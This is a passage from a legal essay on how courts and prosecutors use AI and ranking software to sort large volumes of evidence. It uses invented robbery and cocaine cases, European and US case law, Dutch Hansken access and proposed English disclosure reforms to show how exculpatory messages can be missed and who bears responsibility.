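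### Can judges delegate the reading?

Judges also have reason to use software, since a long trial can produce thousands of pages of exhibits and transcripts. The October 2025 edition of the guidance for judges and magistrates in England and Wales lets them use AI to summarise large bodies of text if they check the summary for accuracy. It advises against using AI for legal analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for what they produce, and they must read the underlying documents themselves. They do not generally have to tell the parties how they prepared a judgment, so a defendant might never learn that a judge had used an AI summary.

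Under this guidance, a judge trying a fraud case could reasonably use AI to build a timeline from 3,000 pages of emails and use it to navigate them, but she would still have to read the emails on which the verdict depended. Jurors have much less freedom. In England and Wales, a juror who deliberately researches the case during the trial commits a crime, and asking a chatbot about the evidence would very likely count as research.

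China's Supreme People's Court expects courts to use AI much more widely. Its December 2022 opinions on AI in the courts support tools that check evidence, recommend similar cases, draft legal documents and warn when a judgment departs from the usual outcome. Under these opinions, AI must not decide cases in place of judges, who may decline its help and remain responsible for the result.

| | England and Wales | China |
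|---|---|---|
| Summarising or organising documents | Allowed, if the judge checks the result | Encouraged |
| Checking evidence for gaps or conflicts | No specific recommendation | Encouraged |
| Analysing the law or suggesting an outcome | Advised against | Similar cases and warnings about unusual judgments |
| Deciding the case | The judge | The judge |

Both systems leave the decision to a person, but a Chinese judge may make it after software has organised the file, checked the evidence and compared the likely result with other cases. Witnesses rarely testify in person in Chinese criminal trials, so the judge relies more on the written file and has fewer chances to hear something unexpected. Because Chinese courts rarely acquit, a warning that a judgment is unusual could discourage an acquittal, but it could also catch an unusually harsh sentence.

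An older rule of German procedure fits this problem well. Courts can skip reading long documents aloud at the hearing only if all the judges, including the lay judges, have taken note of the actual wording. Even an accurate summary would not be enough. The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps judges research and interpret facts as high-risk.

### What happens if a missed message surfaces after conviction?

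In another invented case, a jury convicts a man of robbing a petrol station at 8.40 p.m. He said he had been mending a neighbour's boiler six miles away. The neighbour confirmed this at the trial, but the prosecution suggested she was lying for a friend or had remembered the wrong evening. Police had seized a second suspect's phone, and software had ranked its 40,000 messages. Two years later, somebody opens one that fell below the cut-off. The neighbour had sent it to the second suspect at 8.34 p.m. on the night of the robbery: "He's still here doing the boiler, try him after nine." She had forgotten it and no longer had the phone she had sent it from.

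The message is good evidence because the neighbour wrote it before she could have known that the man would need an alibi. He could still be guilty if he left immediately afterwards, but he would have had to average 60 miles an hour to arrive by 8.40.

In the United States, the defendant would argue that the prosecution had violated the *Brady* rule. He would first have to persuade the court that prosecutors can suppress a message that none of them had read, a question the law has not settled. He would then have to show that the message was material, meaning that there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the result. Under *Kyles*, that probability need only be high enough to undermine confidence in the verdict, so he does not have to show that the jury would more likely than not have acquitted him. The court must also consider all the undisclosed evidence together.

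If the court decided that nobody had suppressed the message, he could still ask for a new trial based on newly discovered evidence, though that is usually harder. In federal cases he would normally have three years from the verdict, and most courts would require him to show that the message would probably lead to an acquittal. Courts do not put percentages on these tests, but evidence that gave him a one-in-three chance of a different verdict might satisfy *Brady* and fail this test. His chances could therefore depend on whether the court treats leaving a message unread as suppressing it.

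In England the Court of Appeal must allow an appeal if it thinks the conviction is unsafe. It considers whether new evidence is believable, whether it would have been admissible at trial and whether there is a reasonable explanation for not presenting it then. The man has a good explanation, since the message was on somebody else's phone in police custody. In *R v Pendleton* (2001), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the conviction is safe. In a difficult case they can test their view by asking whether the new evidence might reasonably have affected the jury's decision to convict.

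The strength of the other evidence would matter a great deal in both countries.

| Other evidence against the man | US materiality test | English test of safety |
|---|---|---|
| A cashier who briefly saw the robber picked him out | Probably material | Probably unsafe |
| The cashier's identification, and a friend's claim that he had admitted the robbery | Arguable, depending on how reliable the friend was | Arguable, with a slightly better chance of success |
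| His DNA on a mask that the robber dropped, and the stolen cash in his car | Probably not material | Probably safe |

The same message might free him in the first row but would probably leave the conviction standing in the last. English prosecutors who had read it before trial would have had to disclose it in all three cases, because it supported his alibi. Both appeal tests are harder to meet, and the judges have to guess how a jury would have reacted to evidence it never heard. They also cannot know how the defence would have used the message to find more evidence, such as the second suspect's reply.

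A German court can reopen a case when new facts or evidence could justify an acquittal. A message that the trial court did not take into account can count as new, even if the police had it all along. So the man would not have to show that the prosecution was at fault.

### Errors that nobody discovers

All these remedies depend on somebody finding the message. An appeal court normally works from the trial record and the two sides' arguments, and does not search the second suspect's phone itself. If the man appealed without the message, he could say only that he had been at his neighbour's, which the jury had already heard and disbelieved. The judges would probably dismiss the appeal, which would make the conviction look sounder than it was.

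A convicted defendant would also find it hard to make the police search the evidence again. In *R (Nunn) v Chief Constable of Suffolk* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that the prosecution's duty of disclosure narrows after conviction. Police and prosecutors must disclose anything they come across that might cast doubt on the conviction, and should make further inquiries if there is a real prospect of finding such material. A prisoner cannot demand another search just in case it helps. The US Supreme Court held in 2009 that the *Brady* rule does not govern requests for evidence after a fair trial has ended in conviction.

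The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, can obtain police material and send a case back to the Court of Appeal. It would be the man's best hope, because it could order a new search of the phone. But he would have to give it a reason to search the phone, and the data might no longer exist. Police must keep relevant material at least until a prisoner is released, or for six months after conviction if the sentence was not custodial. They may return a phone and delete the copy much sooner if nobody identified anything relevant on it.

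The Post Office cases show how much effort it can take to expose even a widespread error. According to Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers*, the problem with Horizon emerged only because 550 claimants brought a very well-funded civil action. The High Court found in 2019 that the software had been unreliable, the Court of Appeal began to quash convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. The sub-postmasters knew that the figures were wrong, and hundreds of them could compare experiences. The man in the robbery case has neither advantage, because he does not know that the message exists and nothing connects his case to others in which the same software ranked an alibi too low.

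Successful appeals are a poor measure of how well courts correct ranking errors, because courts hear only about the errors that somebody discovers. Suppose software hides decisive evidence in 100 cases, somebody later finds it in five of them, and appeal courts quash four of those convictions. The courts would have corrected 80% of the errors they heard about but only 4% of all the errors, and anyone studying the published judgments would find only the five cases.

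## How can the defence test the way evidence was sorted?

Defendants often know better than the police where helpful evidence might be. The man in the cocaine case knows that his cousin borrowed the phone, so his lawyer could probably find the dozen messages within minutes if she could search it. If she can't, she has to work out from the prosecution's description whether the police search would have found them. The European Court of Human Rights has said that the defence should have a chance to help decide how prosecutors search very large collections, but it found no violation on this point in its two main cases on the subject.

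### What should a defence lawyer ask about the search?

A statement that officers used "AI-assisted review" would tell the lawyer almost nothing. She needs details that she can compare with her client's account.

| What she asks for | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| The tool, its version and its settings | Known faults, such as a search that misses words followed by a full stop |
| What went into the collection and what officers removed first | An app the software could not read, or a date limit that cut out some weekends |
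| The search terms and the number of results for each | Nobody searched for the cousin |
| The training labels, or the instructions to a language model | "Relevant" meant only messages about drug sales |
| Where officers stopped reading, and why | They read 4,000 messages of 60,000 because the deadline had arrived |
| The results of any checks on accuracy | The check covered evidence of guilt but not evidence for the defence |
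| Who reviewed which items | Officers read some chats only as summaries |

The instructions are probably the best place to start. They may fill only a page, and a lawyer needs no technical training to see that "find messages about supplying drugs" would miss the cousin. Training labels are harder to use because there may be thousands of them. The lawyer could ask how officers defined a "yes" and read some of the messages they marked "no".

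She should ask how many rejected messages officers read to check the software's accuracy, and how many of those were relevant, because a single percentage could look good even if the software had rejected every message about the cousin. Knowing the software's version matters most with language models, because suppliers update and withdraw them. If the trial is two years after the search, nobody may be able to run the same model again, so the police need to keep its original output.

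A defence lawyer who finds a flaw in the sorting will not automatically get the messages she wants, because an English judge will still want reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds something disclosable. A complaint that the software misses a fifth of relevant documents would probably fail, since every method misses some. She would do better to point to a specific gap, for example that her client says his cousin had the phone at weekends and nobody has searched for messages between the two men.

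### *Einarsson*: who chose the search terms?

The clearest statement about the defence's role in a search comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). Three of the four applicants had run the Icelandic bank Kaupþing or its Luxembourg subsidiary, and the fourth was a major shareholder. Shortly before the bank collapsed in 2008, it announced that a Qatari investor had bought 5% of its shares, but did not disclose that it had lent the money for the purchase. Icelandic courts convicted all four of market manipulation and three of them also of breach of trust.

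The prosecutor had seized data that included an estimated 20 million emails. Investigators used a search tool called Clearwell to find documents containing chosen keywords, and put the results, about 776,000 documents, in three folders. They then searched the folders again, read some of the documents and selected those they thought relevant for the investigation file. The prosecution eventually gave the trial court about 6,300 pages.

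The defence received this evidence and could consult the rest of the investigation file at the prosecutor's office. The defendants could also see their own emails and listen to their own tapped calls, but they could not search the full collection or the three folders. In March 2013 they asked for a list of everything seized. Failing that, they wanted a list of the folders' contents, or at least of the documents in the folders that matched 15 search terms. The Icelandic court refused because no such lists existed and the law did not oblige the prosecution to create them. The government later said that the data was no longer in Clearwell and that a list of the folders' contents would have run to about 15,000 pages. A lawyer could easily search a list of that length in electronic form.

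The European Court treated the full collection and the folders differently. It accepted that prosecutors may need to sift a huge collection, but said that giving the defence a chance to help define "the criteria for determining what may be relevant" was an important safeguard. The Court thought the prosecution had no advantage over the defence, however, because the prosecution did not know what was in the unexamined data either. Without a specific issue to investigate, a defence search of the whole collection would have been a "fishing expedition".

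The Court was more critical about the folders, because investigators had reviewed those documents and rejected most of them without any involvement from the defence or a judge. Another search would have been fairly simple, and the Court said that refusing one would in principle raise an issue under the right to a fair trial. It still found no violation on this point. The defendants had not formally asked an Icelandic court for access to the full collection or for new searches, and had not specified what kind of evidence they wanted. (They won on a separate complaint about a judge's impartiality.)

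In *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pavli*, Pavli (2019) disagreed with the majority about the data. He compared the demand for specifics to asking the defence for the exact location of a needle in a haystack, and thought a defence search would have been no more of a fishing expedition than the prosecution's own. He also pointed out that the defendants had asked for lists based on keywords. This criticism of the majority is convincing because a request for documents matching 15 terms is very close to a request for a search.

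Pavli would have required full electronic access by default, with a judge overseeing the terms early on. That goes further than this case needed, because somebody could have run the 15 searches without giving the defence access to every bank employee's mailbox.

It is unclear how the majority's distinction applies to ranked evidence. Messages below a cut-off resemble the unexamined data in the Iceland case, because no person has read them. But the software has processed and scored every one, and the prosecution can search them at any time. This makes it much harder to say that the prosecution has no advantage over a defence lawyer who cannot search them at all.

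### *Rook*: access without time to read

In *Rook v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a manager at an electronics retailer whom a German court had convicted of taking bribes. Police had recorded about 45,000 phone calls, stored 34,000 text messages and other data sets, and seized 14 million electronic files. The defence received the paper case file, to which police had added transcripts of 28 calls and printouts of about 1,100 files.

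Unlike the Icelandic defendants, Michael Rook could examine everything. His lawyer chose search criteria for the recordings, such as phone lines and dates, and the police copied the matching calls and texts to a laptop for Rook to examine at the police station. He later received a spreadsheet with the date, time and phone lines of each item. An officer had to be present while he listened, and he could not take copies away because the recordings included other people's private conversations.

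Police had loaded the 14 million files into forensic software that cost €4,031.72. The defence received a copy two weeks before the trial began and found it could not open the files without buying a licence. The trial court refused to pay for one, reasoning that a defendant with three lawyers could afford it. In September 2012, three months into the trial, the police supplied copies that the defence could open with free software. The court gave its judgment 108 days later, so the defence would have had to read about 130,000 files a day to finish by then.

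Rook argued that his lawyer had not had enough time or suitable access. The Court unanimously rejected the complaint. It held that the defence did not need to be able to read or listen to every recorded item, as long as it had an effective opportunity to search the data and then examine whatever seemed relevant. It noted that the police had helped the lawyer search and that Rook had not explained how the restrictions had harmed his defence.

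The judgment also contains a principle that helps defendants. Prosecutors must disclose all "material evidence", which the Court said includes anything potentially relevant in the authorities' possession, even if they never considered it. A lawyer could use this to argue that a low ranking does not end the prosecution's duty to disclose a message. The prosecution could answer that *Rook* lets it meet the duty by allowing a search.

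In the cocaine case, a search like the one Rook's lawyer had would be enough to find the cousin's messages. But giving search criteria to the police can expose a weakness in the defence. A search for the cousin might also return messages in which the defendant and the cousin plan sales, and officers would see those. The defendant's lawyer would be safer running the search herself or having somebody outside the investigation run it.

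### Searching encrypted messages in the Netherlands

Dutch defence lawyers can now run some searches of seized data themselves using Hansken, a platform that the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, began developing in 2012. In Computer Weekly's *Forensic Institute provides Hansken viewing method for Dutch lawyers*, Harm van Beek, one of the platform's designers, compares its keyword search to Google and says it can find exculpatory as well as incriminating evidence.

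Access became a serious dispute after police in 2016 seized servers belonging to Ennetcom, a company that sold encrypted phones. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Hansken withstands judicial review* (2018) reports that investigators had used the Hansken system in over 500 cases before a defence lawyer, Inez Weski, asked detailed questions about its quality control, including how the data had got into it. The court held that prosecutors had lawfully obtained and searched 3.6 million Ennetcom messages.

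Three years later, prosecutors were still relying heavily on selections from such data without giving the defence the full sets, according to *Eindelijk toegang tot datasets* (de Jonge and Janssen, 2021). Lawyers who got permission to search with Hansken had to travel to the institute in The Hague. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reports that someone from the institute and someone from the prosecution or the court had to accompany them.

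After a three-month pilot at three law firms, the Netherlands Forensic Institute let lawyers with permission search messages from their own offices. Its *Launch of new Hansken facility* (2023) says the service initially covered messages from Ennetcom, PGP Safe and EncroChat, with Sky ECC to follow. De Jonge, who had criticised the earlier restrictions, tested the service and called it a major step.

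Remote access lets a lawyer look for messages the police missed, but she may still not know how the police found theirs. Seven months after the launch, the defence lawyer de Boer (2023) still complained that the defence had no insight into Hansken's algorithms, what investigators had entered or how they had selected the data set. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has published a general guide to the platform's safeguards, *Forensische waarborgen in Hansken* (2025), which covers securing the original data, extracting traces from it and searching them, but a lawyer would also need the search history from her client's case.

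Dutch courts have not required prosecutors to hand over entire data sets. In one judgment summarised by ccinfo.nl, the court accepted that very large data sets can threaten equality between the two sides, but noted that the defence had repeatedly had the chance to name the data it wanted or search the full set under supervision. Belgian courts can be stricter. According to Computer Weekly, a court in Antwerp refused to give defence lawyers the raw Sky ECC data, even though the lawyers said filtering had duplicated or changed some of the messages.

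Two later European rulings strengthen the defence's position when messages are part of the case against the accused. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a teacher had asked for the raw data behind evidence that he had used a messaging app, and for an independent examination of that data. The European Court of Human Rights found his trial unfair, partly because the Turkish courts had not dealt properly with these requests. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on EncroChat messages that German authorities had obtained from France. It held that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the court's findings. Neither ruling gives defendants a general right to search for messages that the prosecution has not used.

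### What has the English government agreed to?

In England and Wales, Fisher and Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, proposed several ways for the defence to examine a search. The Home Office responded to both in July 2026.

| Proposal | Government's answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| More detail in the DMD, including the technology used and how the prosecution checked it | Accepted in principle | Work with criminal justice agencies on what to include |
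| DMD at least seven days before the first main Crown Court hearing | Too early to commit | Possible pilot, depending on wider court reforms |
| Intensive Disclosure Regime for the most complex cases | Commitment to explore a pilot | Decide how to define the cases it would cover |
| Defence search terms (Leveson's Recommendation 87) | Accepted in principle | Rule-makers and the Lady Chief Justice to consider how to do it |
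| Metadata schedules | Accepted | Amend the Code and write guidance |
| AI-written schedule entries | Aim supported, with changes | Pilots before any wider use |
| Returning a defendant's own material without scheduling it | Rejected in this form | None |

CPS guidance already requires a disclosure management document (DMD) in Crown Court cases. Fisher wanted it to set out the volume of material, the lines of inquiry, the disclosure strategy and the technology involved. The government agreed in principle but opposed making an officer personally certify the tools. It also wants to require only information relevant to the particular case, which is sensible if the instructions officers gave the software count as relevant.

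The timing of the DMD matters because the government also wants the defence to raise disclosure problems earlier. It supports stopping the defence from raising new disclosure issues at trial without good cause. It would also let judges consider how well the defence had engaged with the DMD when ruling on a late request. These measures could be fair if the DMD arrived early and described the search properly, but they would be unfair to a lawyer who learned only at trial that nobody had searched for the cousin. The Home Office worries that a fixed deadline could produce hurried, poor-quality documents. A pilot could test this by comparing DMDs with and without a deadline.

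The Intensive Disclosure Regime would give the defence the most information. A judge could put a case into it after hearing from both sides. The prosecution would have to give full details of how it had configured and used its software. The defence would respond by identifying the issues, saying which search methods it disputed and proposing other material to review. The judge would settle the remaining disputes at a special hearing and decide how the defence could learn about the software or perhaps use it. The disclosure officer and the barristers responsible for disclosure and the trial would attend.

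Southwark Crown Court in London already uses similar measures, which the government may draw on for a pilot. But Leveson would limit the regime to cases complex, serious or long enough to qualify for a special preparatory hearing. The cocaine case would almost certainly not qualify, even though nobody has read most of the phone's contents, so the man's lawyer would have to rely on the ordinary DMD.

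The defence lawyer might gain more from Leveson's Recommendation 87. At present she can suggest search terms, but the prosecution reads the results and has to disclose only those that meet the disclosure test. Leveson would let the defence propose terms, subject to a judge's decision, and have the prosecution disclose the results. If a search for the cousin's name returned 340 messages, including the dozen that matter, the lawyer should receive the dozen under the current rules, provided the officer recognises why they matter. Recommendation 87, read literally, would give her all 340, and she could judge for herself which were relevant.

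She would also receive the cousin's messages about his health or his girlfriend. The Home Office wants requests to be necessary and proportionate, partly because police and prosecutors warned about cost and delay. It also has to decide how the proposal would work with AI tools. A defence lawyer could presumably write an instruction for a language model instead of a list of words, but the results would depend on which model the prosecution used.

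Metadata schedules, which list the date, app, sender and recipient of each message, would help her decide what to request. She could see that one number had sent a cluster of messages on the weekends in question, and her client could tell her whose number it was. Such a list is far more useful than a block entry for "58,000 personal messages", though it could expose private relationships. The government hopes the schedules will also save time by giving the defence a quick overview of the unused material.

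AI-written schedule entries could give a defence lawyer a better idea of what the listed messages say, but she would have to trust the software to include the relevant facts. Leveson recommended using such entries only after successful pilots and a positive evaluation, and the government promised to test them in working conditions. A useful pilot would let defence lawyers read a sample of the original documents and mark any facts missing from the descriptions, because officers who already have a theory of the case might not notice the same omissions.

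Fisher's proposal to return material would have let the prosecution give a defendant a copy of data he had owned or controlled, without listing it all. The government rejected this mainly because police should extract only what they need from a device, and making a full copy would add to existing backlogs. Those are good reasons not to make a new copy of an entire phone, but they are less convincing when the police already hold all 60,000 messages and the man had access to them before his arrest.

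None of the answers included a start date. In August 2026, Eddison-Cook expected future disclosure appeals to depend partly on the unresolved proposals about disclosure management documents and search terms.

### Could the defence check a sample of rejected documents?

Civil litigators sometimes let their opponents check what a tool has rejected. When a US federal judge approved technology-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, the company being sued had agreed to show its opponents the non-privileged documents it used to train the software, including those its lawyers had marked irrelevant. In litigation over the diabetes drug Actos that year, each side nominated three experts to train the software together, under confidentiality rules. Other agreements let the opponent read a sample of the documents the software had rejected.

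This is hard to copy in criminal cases because the police usually hold other people's documents. A company can agree to show an opponent its own irrelevant emails to settle an argument about the search, but a woman who has reported a rape has not agreed to let the defence read a random sample of her messages. The messages in the discard pile are also those that seem least connected to the case. A sample might also identify an informant or reveal that the police are investigating somebody else.

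Civil opponents also have better reasons to cooperate. Both usually hold documents, so a company that obstructs checks may face the same obstruction in return, and the parties can negotiate over who pays. A defendant normally has little to offer the prosecution. He may also have to explain his defence before anyone can recognise a relevant document, whereas a civil litigant has already set out in writing what it wants. As the earlier calculations showed, if only a few messages are exculpatory, a random sample would probably miss them, even if the defence could read the whole sample.

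Courts could borrow a more limited check from a US price-fixing case about chicken. Under a 2018 order, a reviewer would read a sample of the documents without knowing how they had been classified. The other side would then receive the results and copies of any relevant documents the search had missed. In a criminal case, an independent lawyer could read the sample and give the defence only what might help its case.

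The defence could also write the planted messages for a test like the one described earlier. An independent technician would run the test and tell the man's lawyer how many of the planted messages the software ranked above the cut-off, without showing her anybody's private messages. The test messages could reveal her client's defence to the prosecution, so she might want the technician to report only the results until she had served her defence statement.

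### Money, skill and trade secrets

Few defence teams could do all this unaided. In 2024 Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi published interviews with 17 people who worked in public defence in the United States. The interviewees said that when they tried to challenge software such as face recognition, gunshot detection and DNA analysis, they had difficulty finding out how agencies had developed and used the tools, persuading judges and jurors to doubt the results, and getting help from technical experts. The study was small and did not cover evidence ranking. Ranking may be harder to challenge because the prosecution does not present it in court, so a public defender may not know that software was used.

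US federal courts employ coordinating discovery attorneys, who help court-appointed lawyers manage large electronic collections. A similar shared service would suit English legal aid firms, since few could justify buying review software or employing an analyst for one case. The government only partly accepted Fisher's recommendation on legal aid. It agreed that fees should support early work on disclosure, but lawyers have been able to claim payment for such work before charge since 2021, and few have done so.

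Eddison-Cook suggests the prosecution and defence could share a technical expert, as parties sometimes do in English civil cases. The expert would explain the tool to the court and assess how the prosecution had used it, without reviewing all the evidence again. This would cost less than hiring one for each side, but Eddison-Cook doubts it would work in the largest cases and expects it to strain public funds. In an ordinary phone case, the expert could probably check the instructions, settings and cut-off much more quickly.

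Trade secrecy can make expert help more expensive or prevent it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence wanted to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. The developer offered access on terms that required the defence expert to take notes by hand and accept liability for $1 million if the secrets leaked. The developer estimated that reading the code, about 170,000 lines, would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. An appeal court ordered access under a protective order. In 2015 a California court had refused the defence access to the same program's code.

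Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle to testing how evidence was sorted. In the cocaine case, the software gave "mum" a weight of −2 because officers had marked family chat as irrelevant, and reading the supplier's code would not reveal that. The lawyer needs the labels, instructions, search terms and cut-off, all of which the police chose. The supplier's secrets matter more if the software behaves unexpectedly, for example by failing to open certain files. Even then, running test messages through it may be quicker than reading the code.

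### When should the prosecution be able to refuse?

The Icelandic government argued that letting the defence search the copied data would give it investigative powers that belong to the police. If investigators had run their searches at the bank and taken away only the results, nobody would have expected the defence to search the bank's computers. But that comparison is weaker once the state has copied the data and can easily search it again. The defence can also get what it needs without investigative powers if the police run a search it proposes.

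Privacy is a much better reason to refuse. The data seized in Iceland included many bank customers' financial affairs and private messages from the bank's employees. Privacy justifies limits on who can read the messages and how many they can read, but rarely on disclosing how the police searched, because a cut-off or a count of results normally reveals nothing about anybody's private life.

Search terms and instructions can be sensitive. They might name an informant or a suspect the police have not yet arrested. A judge could let the prosecution remove those names and disclose the rest. Prosecutors may also say that publishing their terms would teach criminals which words to avoid. That concern is reasonable for a general list of drug slang, but less so for terms written for one phone, because the messages on it already exist.

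American prosecutors also object that instructions written by a lawyer may reveal her private thinking about the case. US law gives such work considerable protection. She could instead describe what the software was looking for and state whether anyone had asked it to find evidence that helped the defence. An English prosecutor would find it harder to keep the method secret, because the Court of Appeal expects the prosecution to explain what it is doing and what it is not doing.

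The prosecution can justify refusing some searches because they would take too much work, but it should first find out how much work a search would take. In the cocaine case, an officer could search for the cousin's name and number on the weekends in question and tell the lawyer how many messages the search found. The officer could read 40 messages that afternoon, but if there were 4,000, the two sides could agree on narrower dates or ask the judge to decide.

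## Who is responsible when the software misses evidence or misleads its user?

When software leads the prosecution to miss evidence, a court can stop the case or overturn the conviction. The people who bought, configured or relied on the software seldom face a penalty for an honest mistake, because most sanctions against individuals require knowledge or bad faith. Someone who never saw a message can usually say truthfully that they didn't know about it.

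In the invented robbery case, the neighbour's message about her boiler gave the convicted man an alibi, but nobody opened it for two years. Suppose the police force had bought its ranking software from a private vendor. An analyst used it to search for messages about planning the robbery, the petrol station and the stolen cash, and set the cut-off at the top 4,000 of 40,000. The software ranked the neighbour's message 31,000th. The disclosure officer read the messages above the cut-off, listed the rest as one block on the schedule and signed her certificate. The prosecutor accepted the schedule without asking how the search had worked.

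### Five chances to prevent the mistake

| Who | What they could have done | Duty in England and Wales | Possible sanction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Warn users that low-ranked messages may still matter | Its contract with the force | Damages or loss of the contract | The convicted man has no contract with the vendor |
| Police force | Test the tool on evidence that helps suspects | Pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry | Loss of the case; criticism from inspectors | Courts rarely let suspects sue over a poor investigation |
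| Analyst | Have the team read every message from that evening | No separate role in the Code | Workplace discipline | The file may not show who wrote the instruction |
| Disclosure officer | Ask what the search had left out | Examine, list, reveal and certify | Misconduct proceedings | She certified only to the best of her knowledge and belief |
| Prosecutor | Question the block entry | Apply the disclosure test and keep the material under review | An order to explain the failure or pay costs; professional discipline | Nobody noticed the failure before the trial ended |

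The analyst could have prevented the mistake more easily than anyone else. Reading every message sent within an hour of the robbery, whatever its score, might have taken a few minutes. Yet the Home Office's summary of the Code mentions no separate role for the person who configures the software. That person might count as an investigator, or might be a civilian technician whom the file doesn't mention.

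The disclosure officer's duty is much clearer, but her certificate was true. Even if she broke the Code, the breach would not in itself make her liable to criminal or civil proceedings (section 26 of the Act). Her force could discipline her, but it would first have to decide whether she had been careless or had followed the office's usual method. After Liam Allan's trial collapsed, the police and the CPS jointly reviewed the case and blamed a combination of error, lack of challenge and lack of knowledge. They found that nobody had deliberately withheld the messages.

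While a case is before them, judges can sanction the prosecution by postponing a hearing, ordering costs or, as a last resort, stopping the prosecution as an abuse of process. Most of the people Fisher consulted thought these sanctions were inadequate. He looked for a better one but, like two senior judges who studied the problem in 2012, found none. He recommended reminding judges that they can make the responsible lawyer or officer explain a disclosure failure, in writing or in person. No judge would have done so in the robbery case, because the failure came to light two years too late.

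The convicted man would probably get no money either. In *Elguzouli-Daf v Commissioner of Police* (1995), two men had spent 22 and 85 days in custody before the CPS dropped the charges against them. The Court of Appeal held that the CPS did not generally owe a duty of care to the people it prosecuted. A separate scheme compensates victims of miscarriages of justice, but since 2014 new evidence has had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. The boiler message would fail that test, since the man could just about have reached the petrol station by driving at 60 miles an hour.

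Sam Hallam spent more than seven years in prison for a murder in London before the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2012, partly because of photographs on his phone. The police had held the phone, but neither they nor his lawyers had examined it properly. The government refused him compensation, and he lost his challenges in the UK Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights.

Suing the vendor would be harder still. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother in New Jersey sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool also used in Dane County, after a court released a man who then killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. A new EU directive expressly covers software that vendors put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property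 and lost data, not for time in prison.

A vendor is most clearly at fault when it misleads the user. Suppose the screen had displayed "relevant messages remaining: 0" when the software had found only that no unread message scored above the cut-off. The force could sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract, depending on what the vendor had promised. Regulators can also act for misled buyers. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, of exaggerating what they could detect, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. These remedies help the buyer but not a defendant who has already gone to prison.

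### Why can't a defendant sue an American prosecutor?

American prosecutors have absolute immunity from claims for damages over how they present a case. The Supreme Court established this in *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), in which a man whose murder conviction had been overturned accused the prosecutor of knowingly using false testimony and suppressing evidence. The judges feared that defending lawsuits from convicted people would make prosecutors too cautious and leave them less time for their work. They also noted that a prosecutor could still face criminal charges or professional discipline.

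Prosecutors' absolute immunity very probably covers decisions about software. Thomas Goldstein spent 24 years in prison after a jailhouse informant testified against him. He sued the heads of the Los Angeles prosecutors' office for failing to set up a system for staff to share information about informants' deals. In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), the Supreme Court held that absolute immunity covered this claim because managing such a system required legal judgment about what prosecutors must disclose. A chief prosecutor who bought a ranking tool and allowed staff to search only for evidence of guilt could make much the same argument.

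Prosecutors who act as investigators have only qualified immunity, as do police officers. It protects officials unless they violate clearly established law. It would often protect them in a case like this, since no court has clearly established that leaving a message unread counts as suppressing it.

Defendants could also sue the employer, but *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how difficult it is to win. Prosecutors in New Orleans had withheld a laboratory report on blood that could have cleared John Thompson of a robbery. He spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row. A jury awarded him $14 million because the district attorney had not trained staff to follow *Brady*, but the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. It held that he ordinarily needed to prove a pattern of similar violations. Defendants can hardly prove a pattern of missed messages if nobody discovers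 most of them. They would have a better argument if the office had a written policy of searching only for evidence of guilt, because a policy can make the employer liable without a pattern.

Professional discipline has a similar gap. The American Bar Association's model rule requires prosecutors to disclose favourable evidence "known to the prosecutor", so it would not cover a prosecutor who truthfully said that she had never seen the boiler message. It does cover conduct like that of Ken Anderson, a Texas prosecutor who told a judge that he had no evidence favourable to Michael Morton when he did. Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison for his wife's murder before DNA evidence cleared him, and in 2013 a court sentenced Anderson to ten days in jail.

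Hartline and colleagues see some hope in a 2020 change to the federal rules, which requires judges to issue an order about *Brady* at the start of every criminal case. A judge can sanction a prosecutor for breaking the order without having to find a constitutional violation. A detailed order could require prosecutors to run a specific search for evidence that helps the defence, and failure to run it would be much easier to prove than suppression.

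### The moral crumple zone

Even if courts were more willing to hold individuals responsible, they might choose the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when such a system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

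A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her description. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that Uber had not properly assessed the risks or dealt with its drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she had some control.

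At about six seconds per message, the disclosure officer in the robbery case would have needed another 60 hours to read the other 36,000. Blaming her would be unfair if a manager had set the deadline and told her to stop at 4,000. It would be fairer if she knew when the robbery happened and could have asked for a search of that hour, but never thought to. The CPS lawyer who cited two non-existent cases could have looked them up in a few minutes, so blaming the lawyer was reasonable, although the CPS also needed a better system for catching the mistake.

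Elish's argument therefore supports matching blame to control, but not excusing whoever used the software last. Responsibility can also be spread too widely. Fisher found that accountability for disclosure was already diffuse within the UK government, where three departments each control part of the system, and that problems tended to continue until an outside review diagnosed them. He suggested clearer ministerial responsibility or a "Disclosure Tsar" who could recommend changes sooner.

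### Should an officer certify the software?

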